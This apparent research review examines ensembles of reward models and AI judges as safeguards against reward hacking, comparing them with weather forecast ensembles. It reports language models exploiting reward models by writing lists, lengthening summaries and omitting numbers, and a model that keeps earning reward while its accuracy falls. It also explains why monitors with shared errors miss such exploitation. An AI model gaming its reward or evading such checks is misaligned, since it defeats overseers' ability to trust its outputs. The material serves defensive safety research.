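If two answers have equal spread, no value of *k* changes their order. A uniform shortage of spread is fairly harmless here, because increasing *k* has the same effect as rescaling the spread. An answer that all the members overrate equally is a harder problem, because its spread is no larger than an honest answer's.

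Pessimism can even lead to a worse choice than the plain mean. Suppose answer A deserves 5, but the members give it a mean of 8 with a spread of 0.1. Answer B deserves 8, and the members give it a mean of 8.3 with a spread of 0.4. The plain mean picks B. With *k* = 2, A's bound is 7.8 and B's is 7.5, so the safeguard picks A, the worse answer, because the members' scores for it vary less.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* also proves that no analysis of the members' scores can solve this problem without outside evidence or further assumptions. If every member scores long answers higher, those answers may really be better, or they may be no better and every member may overrate them by the same amount. The scores are identical in both cases, so the disagreement between members is too.

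### Two early experiments

Gleave and Irving wanted uncertainty estimates partly to make training more cautious. Earlier researchers had trained language models against a single reward model and sometimes got gibberish with high scores. Gleave and Irving used disagreement for active learning, choosing which comparisons people should label next, but did not test a pessimistic rule.

Gleave and Irving's algorithm repeatedly drew 16 unlabelled comparisons of summaries at random and picked the one on which the ensemble disagreed most, until it had picked 4,096. Reward models trained on these comparisons were no more accurate than ones trained on a random selection. This could have happened even with good uncertainty estimates, for example if all the comparisons were about equally informative. Gleave and Irving therefore tested the estimates directly. They found a rank correlation of at most 0.36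 between disagreement and error, and concluded that poor uncertainty estimates were to blame.

That evidence is weaker than it looks, because even a perfect ensemble can have a correlation that low. Gleave and Irving also extrapolated from their results to suggest that ensembles of thousands of models might be good enough. If their suspicion about the shared pretrained model is right, even ensembles that large would not work, because the extra members would share the same errors.

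The first test of pessimistic rules on language models was much more encouraging. To avoid paying human raters, Coste and colleagues treated the scores of a reward model with 7 billion parameters, called the gold model, as the truth. The gold model labelled the comparisons used to train five smaller reward models, and it also scored the final answers. In some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement between people.

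They then searched through up to 12,500 answers per prompt. With flipped labels, widening the search eventually lowered the gold scores of answers chosen by the ensemble's mean, but not of those chosen by its lowest score or the variance penalty. Compared with a single reward model, all three ensemble rules raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with flipped ones.

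Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The pessimistic rules reduced it but eliminated it only after Coste and colleagues added a small penalty, with a weight of 0.01, for moving away from the original language model. With a single reward model, they needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced the quality of the answers.

They also tracked the variance between members during training. With flipped labels, it rose about 2.5-fold when the language model was trained to maximise the mean, but only about 20% with a variance penalty. So the language model had been exploiting errors that some members did not share, and the penalty stopped much of this. A fine-tune ensemble can give a useful warning, at least about errors that its members do not share.

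### Separate pretraining against separate fine-tuning

Eisenstein and colleagues tested the suspicion about shared pretraining. At each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), they used the 25 reward models described earlier, five from each of five pretraining runs. Models of the same size were almost equally accurate on ordinary comparisons. At the largest size, their accuracy on summaries of Reddit posts averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

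They differed much more on optimised answers. In one experiment, a reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, and the other reward models then scored its choice:

| Size of reward models | Score from the model that chose | Score from models with the same pretraining | Score from models with different pretraining | Share of the gap found by models with the same pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
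| 220 million | 1.99 | 1.91 | 1.71 | 27% |
| 770 million | 2.91 | 2.74 | 2.35 | 29% |
| 3 billion | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 | 47% |

At the largest size, models with different pretraining scored the chosen summary 0.53 points lower than the model that chose it did. Models with the same pretraining scored it only 0.25 points lower, so they revealed 47% as much of the overestimate (last column). On a second task, continuing a conversation with a helpful assistant, this share ranged from 36% to 59%. These shares are probably too high, because models with different pretraining still learned from the same human preferences and may overrate the same summaries.

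The share rises with size on both tasks, which fits the trend Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found in how much disagreement remains after shared training. The gap also grows with the number of candidates. At the largest size, models with different pretraining scored the winner 0.15 points lower with two candidates and 0.53 points lower with 64.

Eisenstein and colleagues then built ensembles of five and measured how often the chosen answer beat an ordinary one from the same language model. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same human preferences. The table gives the win rates for the largest reward models, with 64 candidate summaries or 32 candidate replies:

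| Rule | Summaries, fine-tune ensemble | Summaries, pretrain ensemble | Dialogue, fine-tune ensemble | Dialogue, pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Mean minus one spread | 87.2% | 89.5% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| Lowest score | 86.8% | 88.3% | 78.8% | 79.2% |

Single reward models averaged 85.3% on summaries and 77.9% on dialogue. Fine-tune ensembles therefore gained 2 points over single models on summaries, and separate pretraining added another 2.7. When a different language model that had not seen the preference data judged the results, pretrain ensembles kept their advantage on summaries, but the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly on dialogue.

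Neither pessimistic rule beat the plain mean in any column. The gains at this size came from averaging out individual errors, not from caution about disagreement, so they are little evidence that the spread is a useful warning.

In reinforcement learning, the fine-tune and pretrain ensembles sometimes performed very differently. Eisenstein and colleagues trained the dialogue model against the smallest reward models, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. When they halved the penalty from 0.05 to 0.025, the judge's score fell from 1.50 to 0.04 for the fine-tune ensemble and from 1.75 to 1.22 for the pretrain ensemble. At the lower penalty, subtracting the spread raised the fine-tune ensemble's score only to 0.24 and lowered the pretrain ensemble's to 0.64. These are extreme cases, and with the largest reward models the scores rose when the penalty was halved.

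Separate pretraining did not prevent every failure. About 8% of the replies in the human preference data were lists, and lists were no more common among the preferred replies than among the rejected ones. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble of separately pretrained members, roughly 50% of replies were lists. Training against three of the members individually had the same effect.

The other failures were more uniform. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. News summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid mistakes. This happened with every member, and on that task pretrain ensembles were hardly better than fine-tune ensembles.

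Eisenstein and colleagues think ensembles give good warnings near the boundary between good and bad training examples, but far from the training data all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They demonstrated these failures with the mean rule. A pessimistic rule might have limited the lists, since training against two of the members produced far fewer, but it could have done little about the habits that every member rewarded.

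### Why Coste's results were more favourable

Both teams tested fine-tune ensembles of five, so ensemble design does not explain why Coste and colleagues found such large benefits from pessimism. The explanation is probably that their gold model both supplied the training labels and judged the answers, so any quirk it had counted as correct. If the gold model scored lists highly, a language model that produced more of them would have seemed to improve. Eisenstein and colleagues trained on human preferences and checked the outputs for changes that people might not want.

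Random label flips also favour an ensemble because, unlike a consistent human bias, they do not train all the members to give higher scores to length or lists. The members of Coste's ensembles were all trained on the same flipped labels, but in a different order and with different last layers, so they probably overfitted them in partly different ways. Averaging and pessimism are good at limiting errors that differ between members.

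Model size may matter too. Coste and colleagues got their main results with reward models of 44 million parameters. Eisenstein and colleagues found a slight benefit from pessimism on summaries with their smallest models, where subtracting the spread raised the pretrain ensemble's win rate from 72.1% to 73.1%. They suggest that individual errors are a bigger problem at small sizes. But size cannot explain everything, because pessimistic rules still beat a single reward model when Coste and colleagues used models with 1.3 billion parameters. No experiment has varied the labels, the judge and the model size separately.

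### Later work

A test with checkable answers produced a similar failure. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on school mathematics problems, using other language models' judgments of its solutions as the reward. The reward was smoother with several evaluators than with one. Accuracy improved at first, but with further training it fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising. The model seemed to have found strategies that scored well with all the evaluators.

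This experiment combined the evaluators' judgments into one reward and did not compare pessimistic rules, but it shows that the problem is not limited to noisy human preferences. A penalty for disagreement would have helped only if the evaluators had disagreed about the wrong solutions that earned high rewards.

Other recent methods keep the pessimism but don't get their uncertainty from an ensemble. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts an uncertainty estimate from the score when choosing the best of several answers, but derives the estimate from a single reward model. The estimate is meant to be small for typical answers and large for unusual ones, so an answer can be penalised for being unlike the training data even if every member of an ensemble would have scored it highly. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) optimises for the worst-case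 reward function among those with a given correlation to the learned one. That correlation has to be chosen by hand, and the paper tries values from 0.1 to 0.9.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) still relies on an ensemble. Direct preference optimization trains a language model on human comparisons of answers without a separate reward model, and the trained model's probabilities imply a score for each answer. The method takes the lowest implied score from several such models and treats each score as an independent estimate of the true one. Training the models on different comparisons helps to justify this assumption, but the scores would not be independent if all the models inherited the same mistake from pretraining.

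### What the proofs assume

The theoretical case for pessimism is strong when the set of models is rich enough. Cohen and Hutter describe an agent that assigns a probability to each of a vast number of world-models and updates these probabilities as it observes the world. The agent selects models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until together they hold a set share of the total probability, such as 95%. It then finds each plan's worst expected result under any of those models and chooses the plan for which that result is best.

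They prove that such an agent is unlikely to cause an event that has never happened before, unless its mentor chooses the action. The probability that it never does so is at least

1 − (1 − β)/*w*

where *w* is the initial probability of one particular world-model. This model matches the real world exactly until the event happens, and then predicts zero reward forever. As long as the event has not happened, no observation can count against this model without counting equally against the truth. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore keeps it under consideration and avoids any plan that would trigger the event.

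If *w* is one in a million, the agent must be extremely cautious, with a β of 0.99999999, for a 99% guarantee. The general version of this agent is also computationally intractable, but Cohen and Hutter hope that practical approximations will keep some of its safety.

The proof works because, for every catastrophe in a broad class, at least one model under consideration predicts it. A fine-tune ensemble is a poor approximation in this respect, because five copies of one pretrained model, fine-tuned on similar data, might all miss the same catastrophe.

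*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) explains the same idea with a committee. Each member has a theory of the world, and all the theories fit the evidence equally well. One is correct, but nobody knows which. A majority vote could overrule the correct member, but acting on the committee's highest estimate of harm is safe, because the correct estimate cannot be higher.

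Theories are rarely equally plausible, so Bengio and colleagues search among those that remain plausible given the data for the one that estimates the highest risk. They prove that, with high probability, the true risk is no greater than that estimate. This result requires that the true theory had a prior probability above zero and that the plausibility limit is low enough to keep it in the set.

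The guarantee fails if the true theory is missing and no other theory in the set is at least as alarming. Suppose the committee's estimates of the risk from an action are 1%, 2%, 2%, 3% and 5%, but the true risk is 40%. A safeguard that blocks anything above 10% would let the action go ahead. Without the true theory, more data may not help, because belief settles on the theories that best match the observations overall, and these may predict everyday events very well while underestimating a rare harm. The set needs a plausible theory that is pessimistic enough about the action, even if that theory is not exactly true.

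Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) state this limit explicitly in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which develops the "Scientist AI" design from *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). A Scientist AI would predict the probability of harm and withhold an answer if the predicted risk was too high. They argue that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that causes harm by underestimating risk in a coordinated way across many questions, because nothing in the training would reward that pattern.

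But their guarantee is relative to the beliefs a perfect reasoner would reach from the same starting assumptions and data, and those beliefs can be mistaken. It also doesn't cover honest errors from too little data or computing power. The shared errors of a fine-tuned ensemble are mostly of this kind, so all its members can miss the same danger even if none has any tendency to deceive.

### The cost of refusing too much

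A designer who suspects that an ensemble is too narrow can make the safeguard more cautious. In the calculation with a correlation of 0.8, raising *k* from 2 to about 3.7 brings the failure rate on random answers back down from 16.5% to 3.4%, but the safeguard then rejects many more good answers.

Suppose the spread is 0.5 points and the safeguard accepts only answers whose lower bound is at least 6. With *k* = 2, an answer that deserves 7 passes half the time. Raising *k* to 3.7 reduces that to about 20%, and reduces the chance that an answer deserving 5 passes from 2.6% to 0.3%. Whether the larger *k* is better depends on how bad it is to accept a poor answer. It may be worthwhile for a system that controls dangerous equipment, but not for one that suggests recipes.

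An ensemble with too much spread causes the same problem unintentionally. If five members have unrelated errors of 1 point each, the typical error of their average is 0.45 points. A penalty of two spreads still subtracts 2 points, more than four times that error. An ensemble could also be too narrow on answers that exploit a shared mistake and too wide on unusual but excellent ones. A larger *k* would then reject more of the excellent answers and still accept the ones that exploit the mistake.

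Bengio and colleagues' 2024 experiment shows that the effect can be strong even when the true theory is in the set. An agent repeatedly chose among ten actions with uncertain rewards, and any reward above a limit caused an explosion that ended the game. The safeguard blocked an action if any sufficiently plausible theory gave it too high a risk. When the standard for plausibility was strict, few theories counted and the safeguard rarely blocked anything, so explosions were frequent. When the standard was very loose, the safeguard blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions but the agent earned little reward.

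The harm was milder in the language model experiments. Using the lowest score instead of the mean cut the pretrain ensemble's win rate on dialogue from 81.6% to 79.2%. Coste and colleagues also warn that the lowest-score rule can reduce performance because it is so conservative.

Referring doubtful cases to a person avoids some of this loss but takes the person's time. Cohen and Hutter prove that their agent asks its mentor less and less often, and eventually does at least about as well as the mentor. This works because the agent learns from everything it observes, including the mentor's choices. A fixed ensemble of reward models would keep referring the same kinds of answer until someone retrained it on the human decisions. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor's demonstrations of harmless behaviour could also limit excessive caution, but they leave open how to guarantee that a safeguard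 will not greatly overestimate harm.

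## How to choose what to vary between members

A more cautious rule cannot reveal an error that every member makes. Only members that differ in the right way can do that, and weather centres have tried several ways of making them differ. Each has a rough counterpart for language models, although some of the counterparts are only proposals:

| What weather centres vary | Nearest language model counterpart | Status |
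|---|---|---|
| Starting state, along the fastest-growing directions (singular vectors) | Weight changes that alter scores a lot but barely worsen the fit to the training data | Proposal, with a close relative in use |
| Starting state, along directions that grew recently (bred vectors) | Weight differences that training amplifies | Proposal |
| Observations | Resampled training examples | Tried |
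| Observations | Human labels redrawn for each member | Proposal |
| Approximated processes, at random during the run (stochastic physics) | Random changes to each layer's output | Tried as dropout; a version closer to the original is a proposal |
| The whole model | Separate pretraining runs or model families | Tried |

### Where small differences grow

The atmosphere is chaotic, so a tiny change to a forecast's starting state grows into a large difference within days. By contrast, a small change to a trained reward model's weights usually changes its score only slightly. That difference does not grow over time, because the model's weights are fixed and it scores an answer in a fixed number of steps.

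Differences between language models grow during training. In the branching experiment, two models that started with nearly the same weights ended up disagreeing almost as much as models from separate runs. Differences can also grow while a model writes, because one early word change may alter the rest of the reply, but that does not help a reward model that scores a finished answer. A language model version of the weather methods that rely on growth therefore has to work during training or search directly for small weight changes with large effects.

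### Singular vectors

Singular vectors came out of a discrepancy that Palmer found in the late 1980s. Disturbances grew much faster on one large-scale flow pattern over the Pacific and North America than on its opposite, but a standard stability calculation gave the reverse result. The calculation covered only eigenvectors, which are disturbances that keep their shape as they grow or shrink. It left out mixtures of eigenvectors, which can grow even when each eigenvector is shrinking.

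Palmer explains this in two dimensions. Suppose two very similar patterns, with a correlation of 0.98, both start at size 1. The slow pattern loses 10% of its size at each step, and the fast one loses half. If the starting disturbance is the slow pattern minus the fast one, the two nearly cancel, leaving a disturbance of size 0.20. After one step the fast pattern has shrunk much more, so it cancels less of the slow one and the disturbance grows to 0.42. It then reaches 0.57 and 0.61 before it starts to fade. Palmer draws the disturbance as an arrow whose tail moves towards zero faster than its tip, so the arrow gets longer for a while and turns to point along the slow pattern.

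This cannot happen if the two patterns are uncorrelated. In the atmosphere they are generally correlated, because the wind varies from place to place.

Suppose a matrix *L* turns a small disturbance *x* today into *Lx* two days later. The growth factor is the size of *Lx* divided by the size of *x*. The disturbance with the largest growth factor is the leading eigenvector of *L*ᵀ*L*, called the first singular vector of *L*. Each later singular vector is the fastest-growing disturbance at right angles to all the earlier ones.

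Which disturbances grow fastest depends on how one measures their magnitude. Ideally, a disturbance counts as small if the analysis could easily be wrong by that much. ECMWF used energy as an approximation that was easier to compute. The disturbances that grow fastest by energy start out smaller than ordinary storms and reach storm size within two days, so they survived the smoothing that had destroyed Hollingsworth's random noise.

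The method needs an adjoint model, which traces the effect of a change backwards from the end of the forecast to the start. ECMWF had one because it was developing a new way to combine observations. According to Palmer, no other operational centre had one. Language model developers already have the equivalent in backpropagation, an adjoint calculation that computes how each weight affects the loss.

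A language model version could work as follows. Let *J* describe how each weight affects the scores of a set of unfamiliar answers, and let *H* describe how quickly the fit to the training comparisons worsens as the weights change. The search would look for the weight changes *v* that maximise

|*Jv*|² / (*v*ᵀ*Hv*)

Such a change alters the scores a lot but leaves the model nearly as consistent with what people said. Adding and subtracting several of these changes would give an ensemble. This is a proposal, but it closely resembles Laplace-LoRA, which was much better calibrated than LoRA ensembles in the multiple-choice tests described earlier. Laplace-LoRA also uses the fit to the training data to estimate how far the weights could plausibly move, but it covers all directions in the LoRA weights and does not pick out those that affect the scores most.

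Both methods cover only weights near one solution. If the pretrained model never learned to detect a certain kind of mistake, there may be no small weight change that would enable a member to detect it. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues expect any method that estimates uncertainty around a single training solution to have this problem.

### Bred vectors

The US weather service avoided the adjoint model by letting the forecast model find the growing disturbances itself:

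1. Add a small random disturbance to the analysis.
2. Run the model for a short time from both the original and the disturbed state.
3. Subtract one result from the other and shrink the difference back to its original size.
4. Add the shrunken difference to the next analysis, and repeat.

Only the patterns that grow remain after many cycles. The US service ran five cycles side by side. It made two members from each resulting disturbance, one by adding it to the analysis and one by subtracting it, which gave ten members. It also shrank the differences less in regions where the analysis was more uncertain.

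Bred vectors performed well for such a simple method. Buizza and colleagues describe a comparison from the winter of 1995–96, when the US and European ensembles had similar resolution. The US ensemble was half a day to a day ahead in skill for the first five days, and the European one was as good or better by day 10. In an earlier test with a simplified model, singular vectors, bred vectors and perturbed observations gave comparable results, and the researchers recommended breeding because it was the easiest to set up.

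Palmer objects that breeding shrinks a difference without changing its shape, whereas real observations change the shape of an error because they correct it only on scales larger than the gaps between observing stations. Supporters of breeding replied that singular vectors, unlike bred vectors, depend on a choice of measure. Palmer considers that dependence a strength because the measure can include what the observations have already established.

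A proposed language model version of breeding would train two slightly different copies on the same examples, periodically shrink the difference between their weights, and continue training. Palmer's objection applies here too, because the training data constrains some aspects of a model far more than others. A new difficulty is that the difference in weights could grow without making the copies disagree, so it would be better to measure the difference in their scores. Models that branch off early in training diverge on their own, so breeding may add little to branching early.

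### Perturbed observations and resampled data

The Canadian weather service tried to imitate every important source of error instead of looking for growing disturbances, and used the forecasting system to determine the effects of those errors. It added random errors to each member's observations and also varied the sea surface temperature and the roughness and reflectivity of the ground.

With this method, nobody has to decide beforehand which errors matter, but many of the resulting disturbances fade, as they did in the three-centre comparison. Each member is also a little worse than it could be, because the method adds errors to observations that already contain some.

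For a reward model, the observations are the human comparisons. The usual way to vary them is the bootstrap, which trains each member on a random sample drawn with replacement. Any given comparison is missing from about 37% of the samples and appears more than once in about 26%. Gleave and Irving's random halves are a simpler version of the same idea.

*POETS* applies this idea to language models that search for good designs, such as stable proteins, and learn from the score of each attempt. New attempts arrive throughout training, so there is no fixed dataset to resample. *POETS* instead gives each attempt a random whole-number weight for each member, with an average of 1, which has almost the same effect as resampling. When *POETS* gradually replaced these random weights with equal ones, the members disagreed less and the search went worse, so random initial parameters alone did not provide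 enough variety.

A closer imitation of the Canadian method would draw the labels separately for each member. If 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B, each member would have a 70% chance of being trained with A labeled as better and a 30% chance of being trained with B labeled as better. This is also a proposal, and it needs several votes per pair, or at least a good estimate of how often raters disagree. Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random but used the same flips for every member, so the noise did not vary between members.

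Neither method can reveal a bias that runs through all the data. If every thermometer reads a degree too high, the readings will still be centred on the wrong temperature after random errors are added. If most raters prefer confident answers, almost every resampled set of comparisons will show the same preference.

### Getting disagreement from a shared base

The members in *POETS* are about as closely related as members can be. They share one language model, and each has only its own LoRA correction to the final layer. This makes them very cheap. The table shows the extra cost of training Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems, compared with training a single model:

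| Members | Extra memory | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7% | none |
| 4 | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| 8 | 7.7% | 3.6% |
| 16 | 16.8% | 7.7% |

Beyond eight members, performance hardly improved.

Such closely related members can still disagree strongly with the right settings. *POETS* trains the corrections at a learning rate 10 to 100 times that of the shared weights. In the best runs, disagreement, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, was close to 1 after only 5% of training, then slowly declined as the members' answers became more similar. High LoRA ranks also helped, and 128 and 256 gave the best searches.

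If the learning rate can set how much members disagree, it is harder to argue that a shared base forces them to agree. But the amount of disagreement is then partly a design choice and not a measurement of what the model doesn't know. The members might disagree a great deal about things the base model gets right and still share its mistakes.

A further result suggests that the disagreement between members in *POETS* does carry information about their error. On three drug-design tasks, the correlation between the variance of the members' predictions and their squared error averaged 0.47 to 0.50, not far below the limit of 0.577 for a perfect ensemble. The model in that test had only 47 million parameters.

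In the second result, Qwen3-8B learned to solve programming problems from an average of 2.65 public tests per problem, while about 37 further tests stayed hidden. A single model with the same fast-learning final layer overfitted to the public tests. With the ensemble, gains on the public tests carried over to the hidden ones. So an ensemble that needs little compute can reduce one kind of overoptimization, at least when the shared model can write correct programs. *POETS* uses disagreement to encourage exploration, so the experiment does not test a pessimistic safeguard.

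### Stochastic physics

Stochastic physics varies the model while it runs by multiplying the total change produced by the approximate formulas by a random number. In the first version, each number applied to a box spanning 10 degrees of latitude and longitude for six hours. If the numbers had varied independently at every point, much of the effect would have cancelled out.

Palmer developed the scheme with Martin Miller, who led work on the physical formulas at ECMWF. Miller wanted to multiply the total because the processes have to stay in balance. Suppose condensation warms the air in a storm by 2 degrees while radiation cools it by 1. Increasing the total by 30% raises the net warming from 1 degree to 1.3. Increasing only the condensation by 30% raises it to 1.6 degrees and leaves the two processes out of balance.

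The scheme at first added only about 6% to the spread at day 7, but Buizza and colleagues thought such random changes might increase the spread as effectively as using different models. They considered the question open, because some forecast models are more active than others and so produce more spread anyway.

Most language models are transformers, in which each layer adds an update to a running representation of the text, much as a forecast model adds changes to the state of the atmosphere. One could create ensemble members by running the model repeatedly with new random numbers each time, multiplying each layer's whole update by a number that is shared by several neighbouring layers and stays the same throughout the answer. This is a proposal, but it resembles dropout, a familiar method that switches off random units. *POETS* cites earlier work that found dropout a poor guide to missing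 knowledge, because the uncertainty estimated with it does not shrink as it should when a model learns more.

Random changes also need to be the right size. The AI weather ensemble that Almeida and colleagues built from one network had about the right spread because its training objective rewarded that. A language model ensemble would probably need a similar objective and data with several human judgments per answer.

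### Does Palmer's argument apply to fine-tuning seeds?

The UK Met Office was using a simpler method for its climate ensembles. Each member had the same formulas but different values for the constants in them. Palmer calls it "quite preposterous" to think that this could represent the formulas' errors.

Palmer was thinking of the formula for mountain-wave drag. Changing its constants makes the drag stronger or weaker, but every version still uses linear theory and leaves out the nonlinear effects. The members therefore share the error caused by the formula's form, and their spread is too small.

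Fine-tuning with different random seeds seems to change even less, since every member has the same architecture, pretrained weights and training objective, and often the same data.

The parallel is weaker than it seems, though, because a drag formula has a few constants and a language model has billions of weights. The same architecture can compute very different things with different weights, so fixing it restricts the members much less. They are restricted more by what they all learned from the same pretraining and the same comparisons. Palmer's argument therefore applies in a modified form, because changing the seed varies how a member uses the pretrained model's features but is unlikely to add a feature that pretraining didn't produce.

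Some random choices also matter less than others. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that when models already had different starting weights, varying the data order increased the log-loss spread by only about 4% on average. Fine-tuned members start with the same pretrained weights, so they lack the larger of these two sources of variety, except in any small part of the network that is new.

Palmer's argument also doesn't always hold. ECMWF's newer scheme, which varies the individual formulas, at first produced too much spread near the ground. Varying a fixed set of formulas can give plenty of spread if the variations are large enough and change during the forecast, but that spread may not match the errors.

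### Rewarding members for disagreeing

If members are too alike, an obvious remedy is to train them to disagree. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried this with pairs of models that had shared the first 62.5% of their training. One continued as normal. The other minimised

its own log loss − 2λ × (log-loss spread between the two)

where λ sets how strongly the training rewards disagreement. At λ = 1, this amounts to training the second model to make the pooled prediction as good as possible. The table gives the results for models with 2.8 million parameters, in bits per byte of text:

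| Pair | Average member's loss | Log-loss spread | Pooled loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 1.5421 | 0.0075 | 1.5346 |
| λ = 0.25 | 1.5432 | 0.0089 | 1.5342 |
| λ = 0.5 | 1.5447 | 0.0110 | 1.5337 |
| λ = 1 | 1.5544 | 0.0204 | 1.5340 |
| Entirely separate training | 1.5421 | 0.0303 | 1.5118 |

At λ = 1 the spread was 2.7 times as large, but the pooled prediction was hardly better. Across four model sizes, the rise in the average member's loss cancelled 93 to 106% of the added spread. The second model's disagreement came mostly from new mistakes and did not reveal existing ones. Training the members separately produced even more spread and made neither worse.

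A designer who looked only at the spread-skill ratio could miss this, because the ratio improves from about 0.13 to 0.21 at λ = 1, by the rough conversion used earlier. Multiplying the original spread by a constant would have raised the ratio by as much and left the members intact.

The experiment used one pair per model size, and the largest model had 51 million parameters. It also rewarded disagreement on ordinary training text. Another proposal is to reward disagreement only on unfamiliar answers, where the training data does not determine what the score should be. This might harm the members less.

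### What separate pretraining costs

Separate pretraining is the most direct way to remove errors that come from one particular run, and in the experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues it usually gave better results than separate fine-tuning. It is also by far the most expensive option. Sharing the early part of training saves less than one might hope. If *M* members share a fraction *f* of their training, the total cost in full runs is

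*M* − (*M* − 1)*f*

Sharing the first part of training among members saves compute but reduces their spread. Five members that share the first 12.5% use the compute of 4.5 runs instead of 5, a saving of 10%, but pairs that split at that point lost about 30% of their log-loss spread. Sharing 62.5% halves the compute and loses roughly two thirds of the spread.

The same budget could instead train one larger model. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that most ensembles predicted ordinary text less well than a single model with the same total number of parameters or the same training compute. Their fits suggest that a pair of Pythia models would overtake a single model of twice the size only when each member has between 3 trillion and 1,600 trillion parameters. For DataDecide models compared at equal training compute, the estimate is 20 to 750 billion parameters. On specialised material such as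 chess games and chemical formulas, where members disagree more, many of the ensembles already predicted better than the single model.

Someone who wants only accurate scores on answers similar to the training data should therefore usually choose the larger model. Using several pretraining runs makes sense when the warning matters more than the accuracy, or when the answers will often be unlike the training data.

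If the budget allows several runs, it seems sensible to vary the training text and method as well as the seed. The Qwen pairs, which differ in both text and method, had the largest projected visible share of avoidable loss. This is only weak evidence, because the uncertainty ranges overlap and the Qwen models differ from the others in many ways.

### Different models with the same mistakes

Before the Canadian service added a second forecast model, it asked specialists which physical formulas were equally good and gave ensemble members different combinations of them. In the 2002 comparison, its best single forecast was the weakest of the three centres', yet by day 10 its ensemble mean was nearly as good as the European one. Buizza and colleagues think the variety of models may explain this. They also note that keeping several models up to date took a large and continuing effort.

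Using several models does not guarantee enough spread. Palmer describes a 20-member American ensemble that combined different regional models to forecast radar echoes from storms about a day ahead. Its developers found it very underdispersed.

Models with different names may also have a common ancestry. Knutti, Masson and Gettelman found in *Climate model genealogy* (2013) that most climate models in an international collection had strong ties to their predecessors, and that some shared ideas and code with models from other institutes. Twenty climate models that agree may therefore provide much less evidence than twenty independent ones would.

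Language models are related in similar ways, and they make similar mistakes even when no relation is known. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time expected by chance. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

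Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. In an ensemble, they would in effect have been one model, even if a developer had picked them because they came from different companies.

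More accurate models also agreed more on their wrong answers, even after allowing for company and architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a different measure, which corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Part of this agreement may be harmless. Some questions have one especially tempting wrong answer, and others have an incorrect answer key, so good models would agree on the right answer and be marked wrong.

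This trend seems to contradict Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' estimate that disagreement reveals a growing share of the avoidable loss as models get larger, but they could both be true. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how pretrained models of one design spread their probabilities over the next word, while the other two studies looked at which answer a wide range of finished models picked. The results on finished models are closer to how a safeguard would use an ensemble.

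The effect on a panel of models is large. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. Between pairs of models, the correlation of right-or-wrong errors averaged φ = 0.39. With *k* judges, the number of independent votes that would be equally informative is

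*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

which comes to about 2.2 for nine judges. At the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives the same kind of ceiling, and points out that judges may fail together across the board or only on a vulnerable subgroup of cases.

In the simple model of shared and individual error, members of a perfect ensemble have errors that correlate at 0.5, so nine of them would be worth only 1.8 votes. The panel's two effective votes therefore do not show that its spread is too small. However, scoring answers only as right or wrong hides some of the correlation. If an error occurs when a normally distributed underlying score crosses a threshold, a correlation of 0.39 between errors means about 0.6 between scores. That would give a spread-skill ratio of roughly 0.8, so the panel looks mildly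 underdispersed.

Kohli's nine judges all agreed on 319 of the 1,000 cases, and 29 of those unanimous verdicts were wrong. The panel made about 280 mistakes, so roughly nine in ten came with at least one dissenting vote. Sending every split vote to a human would have caught those mistakes but missed the 29 unanimous ones, and the human would have had to review 68% of all cases. The sample deliberately included many questions that divide people, so ordinary cases should produce fewer splits.

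Adding weaker models can also make the verdict worse. On two other sets of questions, the best single judge was right 84.2% and 91.2% of the time, compared with 77.7% and 88.7% for the panel. This comparison slightly favors the single judge, because nobody could be sure in advance which judge would be best.

### What to buy first

These experiments differ too much for an exact ranking by value for money, but their costs and results suggest an order:

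1. With enough computing power for about one fine-tuning run, train around eight LoRA members on a shared base and give each its own resampled data. Choose the rank and learning rate by checking disagreement against errors on separate answers, and do not simply maximise disagreement.
2. With enough for several fine-tuning runs, start each member from a different public pretrained model. This costs little more than fine-tuning the same number of copies of one model, because other people have already paid for the pretraining. The models should be of similar quality and come from different developers, and their errors should be compared before anyone relies on them. They will also need a common scale for their scores.
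3. With enough for pretraining, run the members separately from the beginning and vary the text and training method as well as the seed. First check whether one larger model would serve the purpose better.

Public models make the second step attractive even for a large developer. They also allow a cleaner test of shared pretraining, because the Delphi family already includes three separate pretraining runs at each size. Someone could fine-tune reward models from all three without paying for pretraining.

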